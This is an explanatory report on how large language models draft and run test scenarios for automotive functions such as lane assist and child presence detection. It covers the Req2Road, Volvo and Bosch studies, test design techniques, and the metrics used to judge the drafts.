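# Test scenarios drafted by language models for safety-critical vehicle functions, and their human review

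## What is a test scenario, and what must it do in a vehicle project?

A test scenario describes a starting situation, an event, and how a vehicle function should respond. In a scenario for a lane assist function, for example, the car travels at 65 km/h between clear lane markings, the driver switches the function on, and the function should become active. Carmakers and their suppliers need large numbers of these scenarios, and engineers have mostly written them by hand. Teams at Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, among others, now use large language models to write a first version. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and they generate text by repeating this prediction. Their output remains a draft until a qualified person has read, corrected and accepted it.

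Many of the functions tested are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can hurt people. A poor scenario for such a function can also lead to harm, because engineers rely on the test result.

### From requirement to test run

A test starts from a requirement, a statement of what the function must do, usually one or two sentences with an identifier. *Multi-Step Generation of Test Specifications using Large Language Models for System-Level Requirements* (Milchevski, Frank and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bosch turns requirements into tests. A requirements engineer writes the requirements. A test developer groups related requirements and makes a test design, which is a table or flow chart of the input conditions and their expected results. Each row of the table, or each path through the chart, gives one scenario. For each scenario, the developer writes a one-sentence purpose stating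 what the test should verify, then one or more test specifications. A test specification is the full written test, with preconditions, steps, expected values and postconditions.

Their worked example, invented because Bosch's real data are confidential, is a lane assist function with three requirements. It may activate only if the car is travelling above 60 km/h, the driver has switched the function on, and the function detects clear lane markings. The specification begins with the ignition on and the car at a standstill. The tester switches the function on and expects the status "Ready", raises the speed to 65 km/h over ten seconds and expects "Active", then slows to 55 km/h and expects "Ready" again. The tester then reads out the failure memory and clears it. The expected values are the test's oracle, the standard for judging whether the observed behaviour is right. The other lines only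 bring the function into the state where the check makes sense.

A test manager decides where each test runs. In a software-in-the-loop test, the function's software runs on an ordinary computer against a simulated car. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real control units sit on a bench while a computer simulates the rest of the car. A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses a real vehicle. The choice matters for any test that involves waiting. According to the *Certified Tester Automotive Software Tester Syllabus* (2025) from ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, software-in-the-loop tests run in simulation time, which can be faster or slower than real time, and the tester can pause them. Hardware-in-the-loop tests always run in real time, so a five-minute wait takes five minutes.

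Several companies may work on the same function. *A Fully Automated, Deployment-Aware Testing Pipeline for IoT-Based Automotive Applications* (Zyberaj, Vintonyak and colleagues, 2026) describes suppliers developing control units and software separately, and a carmaker integrating them late. Suppliers or outside laboratories typically do the testing, often with manually tracked test plans and inconsistent documentation. This is one reason projects want traceability, which means recording links in both directions between each requirement and the tests that check it. Engineers can use these links to see which requirements still lack a test and which tests need review when a requirement changes.

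How thorough the tests must be depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which rates how much risk reduction a safety requirement needs, from A (low) to D (high). ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the scale. A level applies to a particular hazard and the requirements that follow from it, so one product can have requirements at several levels.

### Choosing the cases

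Nobody can test a function at every speed, so testers sort input values into equivalence classes, groups whose members the function should treat alike, and test one value from each. The speed condition of the lane assist function has two classes, up to 60 km/h and above 60 km/h. The Bosch specification covers both with values of 55 and 65 km/h, but a function that wrongly switched on at 57 km/h would still pass.

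Boundary value analysis deals with this by testing at the edges of the classes, where programmers are more likely to make mistakes. If the car reports speed in whole numbers, the boundary values are 60 and 61. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024) also describes a stricter version that adds the neighbours on both sides, here 59 and 62. Suppose a programmer has written "equal to 61" where "greater than 60" belongs. The function is correctly off at 60 and on at 61, so only the test at 62 exposes the mistake.

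Decision tables are for conditions that act together. A full table has an entry for every combination, which for three yes-or-no conditions makes eight, and the number doubles with each further condition. Testers often pick a smaller set. For the lane assist function, four rows go a long way:

| Speed above 60 km/h | Driver has switched it on | Clear lane markings | Lane assist |
|---|---|---|---|
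| yes | yes | yes | operates |
| no | yes | yes | does not operate |
| yes | no | yes | does not operate |
| yes | yes | no | does not operate |

These rows correspond to the four test purposes that Milchevski and colleagues list. The decision table in their appendix is slightly different, and weaker, because two of the conditions are false in every row where the function should stay off. If a programmer forgot the speed condition, the function would still pass all four of those rows, because whenever the speed is too low, another false condition also keeps the function off. The second row of the table above would catch the omission.

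### The child presence function and its five-minute requirement

A child presence detection system checks for a child left in a parked car, where heat can become dangerous. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, awards points for it. Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues (2025) model a simplified version in *GenAI-based test case generation and execution in SDV platform*. They call the function safety-critical but assign it no ASIL. Their version has become a running example in the Mercedes-Benz work on drafted tests.

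Their system starts when the driver switches off the ignition. Within 10 seconds it checks its cameras, microphones, ultra-wideband radio sensors, seat pressure sensors and seatbelt indicators. If it finds a child alone, it notifies the driver and waits five minutes for a response. If none comes, it gives an initial warning. It then escalates in steps, first using the exterior lights and horn, then the climate control, then messaging other carers, then unlocking the doors, and finally calling the emergency services.

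The climate control step has its own requirement, Req_CPDS_04.1. If the system detects no driver response 5 minutes after escalation, it must adjust the heating, ventilation and air conditioning to keep conditions in the cabin safe. The scenario below for this requirement is in Gherkin, a notation that uses the keywords Given (situation), When (event) and Then (expected result). Test tools can link each line to code.

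```gherkin
# Req_CPDS_04.1
Scenario Outline: Climate control after 5 minutes without a response
  Given the system has detected an unattended child in the parked car
  And the cabin temperature is not critical and the battery is charged
  And the climate control is off
  And the driver does not respond at any time
  When <time> have passed since the first escalation warning began
  Then the climate control should be <state>

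  Examples:
    | time       | state |
    | 4 min 59 s | off   |
    | 5 min 1 s  | on    |
```

A Scenario Outline runs once for each row of examples, so this one produces two tests, which together take about ten minutes on a hardware bench. Both are necessary because a car that switches the climate control on immediately fails only the test at 4 minutes 59 seconds, and a car that never switches it on fails only the test at 5 minutes 1 second. The comment in the first line gives the requirement's identifier, which is the simplest form of traceability.

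Reqnroll's *Gherkin Reference*, the manual for one tool that runs such scenarios, strongly recommends using a single When line, as this scenario does. The Then line contains the oracle because it compares an output observable from outside the system with an expected value. It uses "should be" because the tool ignores the words Given, When and Then when it looks for the code behind a line. If the third line and the last line both read "the climate control is off", the tool would treat them as the same step, although the third has to set that state and the last has to check it.

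### What the requirement leaves open

The requirement gives no basis for several decisions in the scenario. The one-second margin, for example, is a guess. If the function's timer is allowed to be off by two seconds, an acceptable car could fail the test.

It is also unclear whether five minutes is a waiting time or a deadline. The scenario uses it as a waiting time, which is the plain reading of the requirement. In Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring* (2026), a protocol newer than the requirement, it is a deadline, and the intervention should start within 5 minutes of the first escalation warning or within 10 minutes of the car locking. A car that turned on its climate control after three minutes would meet that rule but fail the first row of the scenario, while a car that took 5 minutes and half a second would pass the second row but miss Euro NCAP's limit.

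"After escalation" could mean after escalation starts or after it ends. Under the protocol, the escalation warning repeats for at least 20 minutes, so if a programmer counted from the end, the child would go without cooling for at least 25 minutes.

The hardest gap is what counts as a response. Euro NCAP lets a driver who is near the car cancel a warning by unlocking the car, opening a door, or pressing a button on the key or in an app. But cancelling a warning must never change when the intervention starts. Suppose a scenario has the driver press the key and leave the child in the car, and expects the climate control to stay off. That expected result could look reasonable to someone who had read only the carmaker's requirement, but it would be wrong under the protocol. Laboratories check this kind of behaviour under Euro NCAP's *Child Presence Detection Evaluation* (2025), in force since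 January 2026. They run the whole warning sequence without interruption and measure every interval. They then cancel the escalation warning, lock the car again, and check that a new one begins within 90 seconds.

The protocol also allows exceptions. A carmaker may have the intervention start at once when the cabin temperature becomes critical, and climate control may stop when the battery runs low, for example below 10%. The second line of the scenario excludes both cases, so each needs its own scenario. The oracle also covers only part of the requirement. It checks only that the climate control is on, so a fan blowing hot air into a hot car would pass.

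Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues (2026) later rewrote the requirement in *Req2Road*, as part of a set of 36 for the whole function. The new version refers to a "valid acknowledgment", replaces the five minutes with a named time limit, adds a named safe temperature range, and requires the system to respect battery limits. This is an improvement because each gap now has a name, but someone still has to supply the numbers and define "valid" before a test can have a correct oracle.

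### When the test itself is wrong

Suppose the second row of the scenario had 4 minutes 1 second where it should have 5 minutes 1 second. A correct car would fail the test, which is a false failure. An engineer would investigate, find the mistake in the test and fix it, which would take some working hours and perhaps some time on the bench. A false failure does more damage if the engineer trusts the test and changes the car's timer to match it.

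A false pass is a test that passes although the function is faulty. It is more dangerous than a false failure because a pass gives nobody a reason to investigate. One test script printed by Zyberaj and colleagues in the pipeline paper makes the emergency call itself and then checks that the call took place, so a car that never called for help on its own could pass. The draft published for the climate control requirement likewise switches on the climate control itself. If the function works today, such a test is right only by luck, and it will still pass after a software update breaks the function.

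Traceability does not solve this problem, because a link records only that a person or tool has connected a test with a requirement, not that the test would detect a fault. The same pipeline paper has a matrix that links seven scenarios to nine requirements for the child presence function, and every requirement has at least one link. The links themselves also need checking, since the matrix links the climate control requirement to two scenarios but not to the one in which the driver reacts after the climate control has come on. In *Req2Road*, Zyberaj and colleagues warn that tests can run and still be ineffective if their checks are weak or negative cases are missing, and they call the correctness of the oracle a key risk.

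### Prompts, retrieval and hallucinations

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a language model. In *Req2Road*, the prompt for drafting scenarios contains a short description of the task, the requirements, a flow chart of the escalation, an example of Gherkin, and an instruction to ask for clarification if anything is ambiguous.

A prompt cannot usefully hold everything a company knows about a car. Retrieval means searching a store of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. Zyberaj and colleagues use it to pick a short list of, for example, 16 candidates from a signal catalogue of 982 entries. A signal catalogue lists the valid names for a vehicle's sensor values and commands, and a test that uses any other name will not run properly.

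A hallucination is a detail in a draft that no source document supports, such as a signal name missing from the catalogue. If a model adds "within 2 seconds" to the climate control scenario and no document contains that figure, the figure is a hallucination even if it is sensible. The one-second margin in the hand-written scenario has no source either, but the person who chose it knows that and can ask the requirements engineer for the real tolerance.

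## How does a language model turn a requirement into a test that runs?

*Req2Road*, which Mercedes-Benz, the University of Stuttgart and the Technical University of Munich published in February 2026, joins prompts, retrieval and test code into one pipeline. It starts from the 36 requirements for the child presence function and a flow chart of the escalation, and ends with a Python program that sends commands to a car and reads its signals. Zyberaj et al. (2026) split the work into steps so that each model has a small task and an engineer can check each result before the next step uses it.

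| Step | Input | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the diagrams | State diagrams | Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | States, transitions and possible signals |
| Draft the scenarios | Requirements, flow chart, Gherkin example | GPT-5 | First Gherkin draft |
| Shortlist signals | Catalogue of 982 signals | Retrieval | A few candidates, for example 16 |
| Map the signals | First draft, shortlist | GPT-4o-mini | Refined scenario with valid signal names |
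| Write the test code | Refined scenario, two code examples | GPT-4.1 | Python test code |
| Run the test | Test code | Simulation, then a car | Pass or fail |

The table lists the models named at the start of the paper's description of the implementation, but the paper names different models for the same steps elsewhere. The passage on test code first gives GPT-4.1 and later GPT-5, and the conclusion attributes the Gherkin drafts to a "GPT-4 class model" instead of GPT-5. Anyone who repeats the study with a newer model will therefore not know exactly which model they are comparing it with.

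### From requirement to first draft

Qwen 2.5 VL is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the diagrams better, but Zyberaj et al. chose Qwen because a company can run it on its own computers and keep its documents in-house. They also advise keeping requirements in-house, but for the drafting step they sent their own to GPT-5, which runs only on outside servers. That did no harm because the function was simplified and modelled on public guidelines. A carmaker with confidential requirements would need a local model for this step too. Zyberaj et al. describe local models as slightly less accurate, so the carmaker may not get the same results.

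The drafting prompt begins "You are a software testing assistant specialized in automotive safety systems." It requires each scenario to match one step or transition in the flow chart and to state its timing explicitly. The researchers also used few-shot prompting, which includes examples of the desired output in the prompt, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer.

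In the scenario for the climate control requirement, the event is "When T_ACK_2 elapses with no valid acknowledgment", and the first expected result is "Then CPDS state becomes S5 HVAC Intervention". T_ACK_2 is the named time limit from the rewritten requirement, and S5 is a state in the flow chart. Nearly every line ends with a requirement identifier, so a reader can trace individual lines to requirements, which a single identifier at the top of the scenario would not allow. The battery levels and the limits of the safe temperature range are placeholders that a table of examples has to fill.

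One expected result contains a condition. If the battery is low but not critically low, the function should give priority to low-energy cooling or ventilation. Gherkin has no "if", so a test tool treats the condition as ordinary text, and the code behind the line has to check it. A reviewer who reads only the scenario cannot tell whether the code does this correctly. Two scenarios, one with a charged battery and one with a low battery, would make the condition explicit in the text the reviewer reads.

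Of the 36 requirements, 32 (89%) became executable scenarios without modification. The other four needed targeted changes, mostly because the requirements left edge cases or "or" conditions incomplete.

### Finding the right signals

The refined scenario uses the signal name Vehicle.Cabin.Infotainment.HVAC.AutoOverrideActive to check that the climate control is on. Such names follow the Vehicle Signal Specification (VSS), which arranges signals in a tree and separates its levels with dots. Zyberaj et al. add these names in a separate step, partly to avoid overloading the model and partly because the scenario is easier to check in plain words before the names are added.

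The test of the mapping used four reference signals. GPT-4o-mini found all four when given 16 candidates, but when given the whole catalogue of 982 signals, it found two and added four wrong ones. Smaller models that a company could run itself also added many wrong signals. A wrong choice may be the valid name of another signal, in which case looking it up in the catalogue will not reveal the mistake.

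The result is good evidence for using a shortlist, but it doesn't show much about how reliable the whole step is. With four reference signals, one miss changes the score by 25 percentage points. The researchers describe the 16 candidates as curated, and the list evidently held all four right answers. In daily use, retrieval has to produce the list. If it leaves out the right signal, the model can only choose a wrong one or report that nothing fits.

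A draft may use signals that don't exist. In the predecessor of this pipeline, from September 2025, Zyberaj and colleagues manually replaced signals in the draft that were missing from their platform's standard set.

### Writing the test code

Behave is a test tool for Python that runs Gherkin scenarios. Programmers call the code behind each line a step definition. A simple one for an expected result could look like this:

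```python
@then("the automatic climate override is on")
def check_override(context):
    path = "Vehicle.Cabin.Infotainment.HVAC.AutoOverrideActive"
    values = context.client.get_current_values([path])
    assert values[path].value is True
```

The first line links the code to the words in the scenario. The next lines fetch the signal's current value from KUKSA, a program that stores signal values and passes them between the test and the vehicle software. The last line is the oracle, which fails the test if the value is anything other than true.

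The model writes such code from the refined scenario and two short examples, one of how to use KUKSA and one of a Behave test. Zyberaj et al. chose KUKSA because tests must be able to overwrite sensor values, for example to simulate a child in the car.

The researchers measured the quality of the code with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. Language models can give a different answer each time, so one attempt is a shaky basis for judging them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a formula for estimating this probability. The model attempts a task n times, and c of the attempts are correct. Then

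pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and three are correct. Its pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3, and its pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. With several tasks, the score is the average over the tasks.

Every model in *Req2Road* reached a pass@1 of 1 for a single requirement, and the models also wrote correct code for two requirements combined. With three combined, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 produced no fully correct code, and only GPT-4.1 reached a pass@3 of 1. On a single task, this score means that at least one of any three attempts is correct, though the first may still be wrong. GPT-4.1 did better here than the newer GPT-5, but with so few tasks the order of the models could easily be due to chance.

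A high pass@k helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues had hand-written tests for all 164 of their programming problems. One of their models solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose from 100 attempts. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. A carmaker that asks a model for a test has no existing tests to check the attempts with. It can run every attempt against a working function and discard those that crash or fail, but a test that checks nothing will pass. Zyberaj et al. conclude that for richer scenarios the first answer to a single prompt can't be trusted, and they keep human review in the process.

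### Three levels of "executable"

The 32 of 36 result is about scenarios and does not mean that 32 requirements were tested on a car. A test can be executable at three levels, and there is less evidence for each level than for the one before it.

| Level | What works | Evidence in *Req2Road* |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The Gherkin is ready for test code without modification | 32 of 36 requirements |
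| Simulation | The test code runs against simulated vehicle software | Climate control step; the published log has one scenario with eight steps, all passed |
| Vehicle | The same test code runs on a real car | Climate control step on one production car |

The researchers ran the simulation on digital.auto, an online platform for trying out vehicle software. They wrote a prototype of the child presence function by hand. It covers only the logic that the climate control scenario needs, so tests for most of the other requirements had no function to run against. In the published log, the prototype reacts to the changed signals and returns to standby after the intervention, as the scenario specifies.

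The vehicle test used a child seat with a dummy in the back of a car. A small control unit on the dummy played recorded crying and produced vibrations. The test ran on a laptop, which accessed the car's signals through a computer in the boot. Only the connection settings had to change from the simulation. The test code triggered the climate control intervention and then put the function back into standby. The car's display showed the temperature rising from 18 °C to 22 °C.

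This run shows that code written by a model can control a real car through standard signal names, which is a step beyond simulation. It is weaker evidence about the child presence function, because the test code itself triggered the intervention. A stronger test would leave the dummy in the car until the time limit passes and check whether the car starts the climate control by itself. The researchers also did not plant faults in the function to see whether the tests would detect them.

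Some of the progress since the 2025 study by Zyberaj and colleagues came from better infrastructure. In that study, they used GPT-4o on only two climate control requirements. They had to write a small Gherkin interpreter, and the platform accepted only a single file. The platform's engineers then helped remove these limits, and the 2026 version runs on the ordinary Behave tool.

The study covers one function on one platform and one vehicle configuration, and it makes no controlled comparison with manual work. Zyberaj et al. present it as a demonstration that the design is feasible, and the results support that claim. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the failure with three combined requirements may not occur with current ones. Repeating the study would take little preparation because the researchers published the full set of requirements with the paper.

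### A whole test process at Volvo

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Group, automated more of the process, for a much simpler function. *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs* describes their work on a web server in Volvo's trucks. Tablet apps use this server to read values such as speed or change settings such as the cabin climate, through access points called application programming interfaces (APIs).

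Testing the server took two to three full-time engineers. For each new API, they read its specification, looked up the related vehicle states in several documents, chose test values, wrote the test code, added it to a nightly run and investigated failures. Much of this work was translating between different names and values for the same thing. For example, to switch the air conditioning to economy mode, the server might have to send the value 1 over CAN, the network that connects a vehicle's control units, while the virtual vehicle, a simulator that stands in for the truck, might store the same mode as 2. Different teams maintained the tables of these names and values, which used different abbreviations and units and had occasional spelling mistakes.

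The researchers kept the order of the steps and used a language model for those previously done by hand. Their tool, SPAPI-Tester, calls the model six times for each API. In one call the model reads the specification, in four it matches names and values across the tables, and in one it chooses the test values. If an answer has the wrong format, the tool repeats the call. Fixed templates then turn the values into test code, whereas in *Req2Road* the model writes the program freely.

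The oracle is also simple. A test either changes a setting through the API and checks that the virtual vehicle has the matching value, or sets a value in the virtual vehicle and checks what the API returns. Once the tables match, the expected result is known, so nobody has to decide what counts as a valid acknowledgment or when a five-minute period begins.

| Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
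| 41 APIs known to work | How many pass all their tests? | 93% with GPT-3.5, 95% with Llama 3.1 70B, 98% with Llama 3 70B and with GPT-4o |
| 12 APIs with tests written by experts | How much of the experts' tests does the tool cover? | From 73% with GPT-3.5 to 85% with GPT-4o |
| 109 APIs in development, 38 of them faulty | Does the tool find the faulty ones? | All 38, with 4 false alarms |
| 193 new APIs | What does it find in practice? | 23 test failures, 22 from problems in the APIs and 1 from an error in reading the documentation |

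The results for the 109 APIs are the best evidence, because vehicle experts had marked the faulty ones. The tool wrongly flagged only four of the 71 that worked. The first row of the table is weaker evidence, because it counts only false failures, and a test that checked nothing would have scored 100%. The tool also found real faults in the 193 new APIs during daily work, but no experts had marked the faults in advance, so the number it missed is unknown.

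With GPT-3.5, SPAPI-Tester took about 11 seconds to write the tests for one API and another 45 seconds to run them. Four Volvo specialists estimated from memory that an engineer usually needs about two hours to write the tests. Even if that estimate is far off, the tool would still be much faster.

In a small comparison, two engineers wrote tests for the 12 APIs in the table. One engineer's tests passed on 10 of them and the other's on 11. Both engineers confused similar entries, such as a driver's reduced and regular weekly rests. Wang and colleagues compare the engineers' average of 87.5% with the tool's 93% to 98%, but the tool's figures come from the 41 APIs. Coverage is a fairer comparison because both figures are for the 12 APIs. The engineers covered 82% and the tool with GPT-4o covered 85%, which is practically the same.

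Wang and colleagues describe the process as fully automatic, but developers still decide whether a failure is a real fault and fix it if so. The tool skips any value whose documentation lacks a unit or a type, which lowers coverage by about 15 percentage points, and lists these gaps for the developers. All tests ran on a rig with the virtual vehicle, not on a truck.

The researchers attribute their success to the kind of work involved, which needs judgment but no creativity. That seems right, and it limits how far the result extends. A model has many more ways to make a mistake when a function has timers, several states and competing conditions than when a server just passes values along.

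In March 2026, part of the same group moved from tests to the software itself. In *LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the code for 192 of the server's access points, which use 776 signals. A separate call to the model wrote tests, and the model then corrected its code until the tests passed. The share of correct code for reading and writing signals rose from 93.4% to 100%. Using the tests to correct the code brings a new risk, because both come from the same signal definitions. A mistake in a definition, or a misreading that occurs in both calls, can pass unnoticed.

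This system sends unclear matches between API values and signals to an expert. When engineers with a coding assistant did all the matching themselves, the overall score, which combines correctness and completeness, rose from 93.7% to 97.2%, but the work took about two and a half hours longer per access point.

### Newer systems

*Req2Road* had trouble with three requirements at once, and real functions have hundreds. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) criticises earlier pipelines for handling each requirement separately and so leaving out tests of how requirements work together. Its pipeline groups related requirements and summarises each group. A model then writes tests for single requirements with the summary as context, and writes further tests for the group as a whole.

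*Automatic Generation of vTESTstudio Test Cases from Natural Language Requirements* (Pan and Zhao, 2026), a master's thesis at Volvo Cars, describes a pipeline that turns requirements into test tables for a commercial tool. Pan and Zhao compared the tables with existing tests but did not check whether the tool would accept or run them.

Other systems run their tests in different environments. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) turns requirements for automatic emergency braking into settings for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Direct translation, such as from a stated sensor range to the matching setting, worked reliably, but coordinating the movements of several road users in space and time remained difficult. In *ARIA* (2026), several cooperating models take test scripts that people have so far carried out by hand, run them on a car's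 infotainment system and judge the results. *Multi-Agent LLM Architecture for Systems Engineering Automation* turns requirements into both code and tests, and lets an engineer approve, change or reject the intermediate results at certain points.

Vendors also say their tools can take a requirement all the way to a running test. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Hyperpilot, dSPACE Automate Testing for Safety-Critical Automotive Software*, Hyperpilot Studio turns requirements into complete test suites. Engineers can export these to software from dSPACE, a maker of test equipment, and use the same test logic in software-, hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop tests. Engineers still have to review the coverage, assess edge cases and sign off the results, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. These product descriptions do not replace a trial with known faults like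 the one at Volvo.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), which is about software in general, sets a stricter standard for tests than running successfully. The model writes tests from the requirements without seeing the program's code. The researchers then run these tests on the real program and on copies with small deliberate faults, and compare how many faults they catch with how many the project's own tests catch.

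## Do intermediate steps and added context improve the drafts?

*Req2Road* turns a requirement into a scenario in one step. Other pipelines first produce an intermediate form, such as a decision table, a sentence in a restricted grammar or a list of logical steps. Many also add context to the prompt, such as tests from earlier projects. Showing the model an earlier test makes its drafts look much more like those of human testers. There is less evidence for intermediate forms, and almost none of it concerns whether the tests find more faults.

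### Tools from before large language models

Older programs needed intermediate forms because they could not process free text. *Generating Test Scenarios from NL Requirements using Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Arora, Herda and Homm, 2024) cites a review of 30 studies published up to 2018, only 21% of which generated tests from requirements in ordinary language. Most methods needed a template or a formal notation.

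UMTG, a tool that researchers tried on automotive sensor systems, is an example of the work involved. An engineer first writes use cases, which describe step by step how a user or another system interacts with the function. These must be in a restricted form of English, with fixed keywords for conditions and alternative paths. The engineer also draws a model of the objects in the system and their properties. UMTG then turns the conditions into formal constraints, and a solver searches for input values that satisfy them along each path. For the child presence function, one constraint might require more than five minutes without a response, and the solver would pick a time longer than that.

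CiRA needs less preparation. It picks out requirements that contain a condition, labels the causes and effects, connects them in a graph, and derives a small set of test cases from that graph. For three conditions joined by "and", it needs only the four combinations in the lane assist table at the start. CiRA is of little use for requirements without a condition, and someone still has to turn its test cases into steps with real signals and values.

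Both tools derive tests by fixed rules, so the same constraints or the same graph always produce the same tests, whereas a language model may write a different draft each time. The fixed rules also let an engineer trace a wrong test back to the sentence or rule behind it. But both tools require modelling effort, especially UMTG, and engineers must repeat that work whenever the requirements change. Current designs have a language model write the intermediate form to try to regain some of this control.

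### From requirement to specification at Bosch

Milchevski and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, follow the same order of work as Bosch's test developers:

1. A developer enters the requirements. The system searches past projects for similar ones and displays the test specifications linked to them, and the developer picks one or more as examples.
2. The model suggests up to three test design techniques and draws up a decision table or a chart, which the developer can edit.
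3. The system takes one scenario from each row of the table or each path through the chart.
4. The model writes a purpose of at most 250 characters for each scenario, and the developer chooses which purposes to keep.
5. The model writes a specification from the purpose, the scenario, the requirements and the examples.

One requirement may need several tests, and one test may cover several requirements, so a model cannot simply write one test for each requirement. The test design, a table or chart, solves this by combining the requirements before the model writes the tests.

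The search in the first step must handle Bosch's own language, including abbreviations such as "LAF", which can mean "lane assist function" or "load adaptive friction". The researchers therefore trained the search model further on Bosch's documents and on about 17,000 pairs of requirements that differ only in an abbreviation. In a test on 93 pairs of similar requirements, the model ranked the right match first in 54% of cases and among the first ten in 91%, compared with 46% and 83% for a plain keyword search. A developer who looks through ten results will therefore usually find a good example, but a system that always used the first result would often use a poor one.

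To measure the quality of the drafts, the researchers took 98 existing specifications and had the model write them again. Their main measure was ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. Let L be the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the draft has n words and the original has m, then

precision = L / n

recall = L / m

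ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is usually multiplied by 100. If the expected outcome is "the climate control should be off" in the original and "the climate control should be on" in the draft, five of the six words match. The draft scores 83, although every car that works correctly would fail the test. A draft with the outcome "Cooling has not started" would score 0, although it means nearly the same as the original.

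The researchers added one kind of help at a time. GPT-4o also compared each draft with the original and rated it. The published ratings appear to be out of 100.

| The model receives | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 12.75 | 20.52 |
| Also the test purpose | 14.47 | 18.96 |
| Also an example found through similar requirements | 37.53 | 28.76 |
| Also an example found through a similar purpose | 44.46 | 33.71 |
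| Also an instruction to follow ISO standards | 44.12 | 34.74 |

Adding the purpose, which the intermediate steps produce, raised ROUGE-L by less than two points and slightly lowered GPT-4o's rating. Examples accounted for nearly all the gain. The purpose helped indirectly, because searching for examples with a similar purpose added another seven points. The researchers did not try examples without a purpose, so the two effects can't be fully separated.

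Milchevski and colleagues conclude that the model needs examples of system tests to reproduce their specific language. That explains why ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, rose more steeply than GPT-4o's rating. Familiar wording is useful because testers have to read these documents and other software has to process them. But the 32-point gain in ROUGE-L does not mean that correctness improved by as much, and even the best drafts received only about a third of the maximum rating.

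A good draft can also get a low ROUGE-L score. The researchers compared the model's test designs with 50 made by hand, and scores ranged from 20 for use cases to 36 for flow charts. They suspect that the model tried to cover every combination, while the developers had chosen the cases that mattered in earlier projects. Extra rows lower the score even if they would catch a fault.

### An earlier result from Austrian Post

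Arora and colleagues had already found a similar effect with RAGTAG, a tool for drafting tests of the app that Austrian Post's delivery staff use. RAGTAG gives the model the requirements, a short description of the scenario, passages from the user manual and, optionally, one example of a finished scenario. It has no intermediate form. The researchers compared its drafts with existing scenarios from a project with 75 requirements.

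| Model | Passages from the manual | ROUGE without an example | ROUGE with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0.151 | 0.419 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 0.161 | 0.406 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0.149 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 0.159 | 0.373 |

When the model was given a single passage of context, adding one example nearly tripled the score and mattered far more than the choice of model. Adding two more passages raised the score slightly when there was no example but lowered it when there was one. Arora and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have distracted the model from the task.

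Four experts then judged 30 new drafts by GPT-3.5 from two projects. They were satisfied with 11 of the drafts on every criterion and rejected four, partly because of poor requirements or descriptions. The other 26 averaged 4.77 out of 5 for being easy to understand but only 3.69 for correctness. Many of the errors were missing or inaccurate steps that only someone familiar with the app would know. In one published example, a tester has to switch the app from preparation mode to delivery mode, a step missing from the requirements. An example given to the model can supply such a step, but only if it comes from a similar enough part of the app.

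### Rewriting the requirement in a stricter language

*LESS Guidance* (Shrestha, Schlingloff and Großmann, 2026), from the Fraunhofer FOKUS research institute in Berlin, describes a pipeline in which a model rewrites each requirement in LESS, the Language for Embedded Safety and Security, before drafting a test. Sentences in LESS look almost like English but follow a strict grammar, with fixed places for the conditions, the component, the obligation, the action and its object.

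One of their examples is a requirement that a server should be able to change the current pressure if auto mode is on. In LESS, it becomes:

```text
WHILE auto_mode IS selected
THE server SHALL BE ABLE TO adjust current_pressure
```

Rewriting a requirement in LESS means choosing WHILE, IF or DURING for a condition, and so deciding whether the condition is a trigger or must hold throughout. This choice can expose an ambiguity but cannot supply missing information. For example, rewriting the climate control requirement would not reveal whether Euro NCAP treats the five minutes as a waiting time or a deadline.

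Constrained decoding makes a model keep to a grammar by blocking any next word, or part of a word, that would break a rule. This guarantees a valid sentence but takes more work to set up and slows the model down. Shrestha and colleagues instead explain the grammar in the prompt, add a few examples, and check the result afterwards.

*LESS is More* (2026) tested whether rewriting requirements in an intermediate form, LESS, improves the test cases that models draft from them. The test used 25 requirements from a published safety concept for engine control units, with five more as examples, and three models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a compressed version of Llama 4. Most of the rewritten requirements matched the reference exactly, and the larger models rarely hallucinated. The models then turned the LESS sentences into test cases with a high success rate, while drafts made directly from the original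 requirements contained hallucinations and wrong details. A medical case with 28 requirements for a heart pump, using slightly older models, gave the same result. The paper concludes that the intermediate form "substantially improves" the accuracy of the test cases.

This comparison is the most direct published evidence for intermediate forms, because the same models drafted tests with and without them, but it is small. The hallucinated test the researchers chose as an example came from Llama 3.1 8B, by far the smallest model in the trial, so a company that uses a larger model may gain less.

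In the abstract of their talk, Shrestha and colleagues warn of sentences that obey the grammar but have the wrong meaning. Their slides contain a possible case. A requirement for the heart pump states that the user should "immediately" receive a message if a combination of parts is not recommended. The LESS version requires the message but omits "immediately", and a grammar check would not catch the omission because the sentence is still valid. A test drafted from that sentence would not need to check the delay, so a device that displayed the message an hour later could pass.

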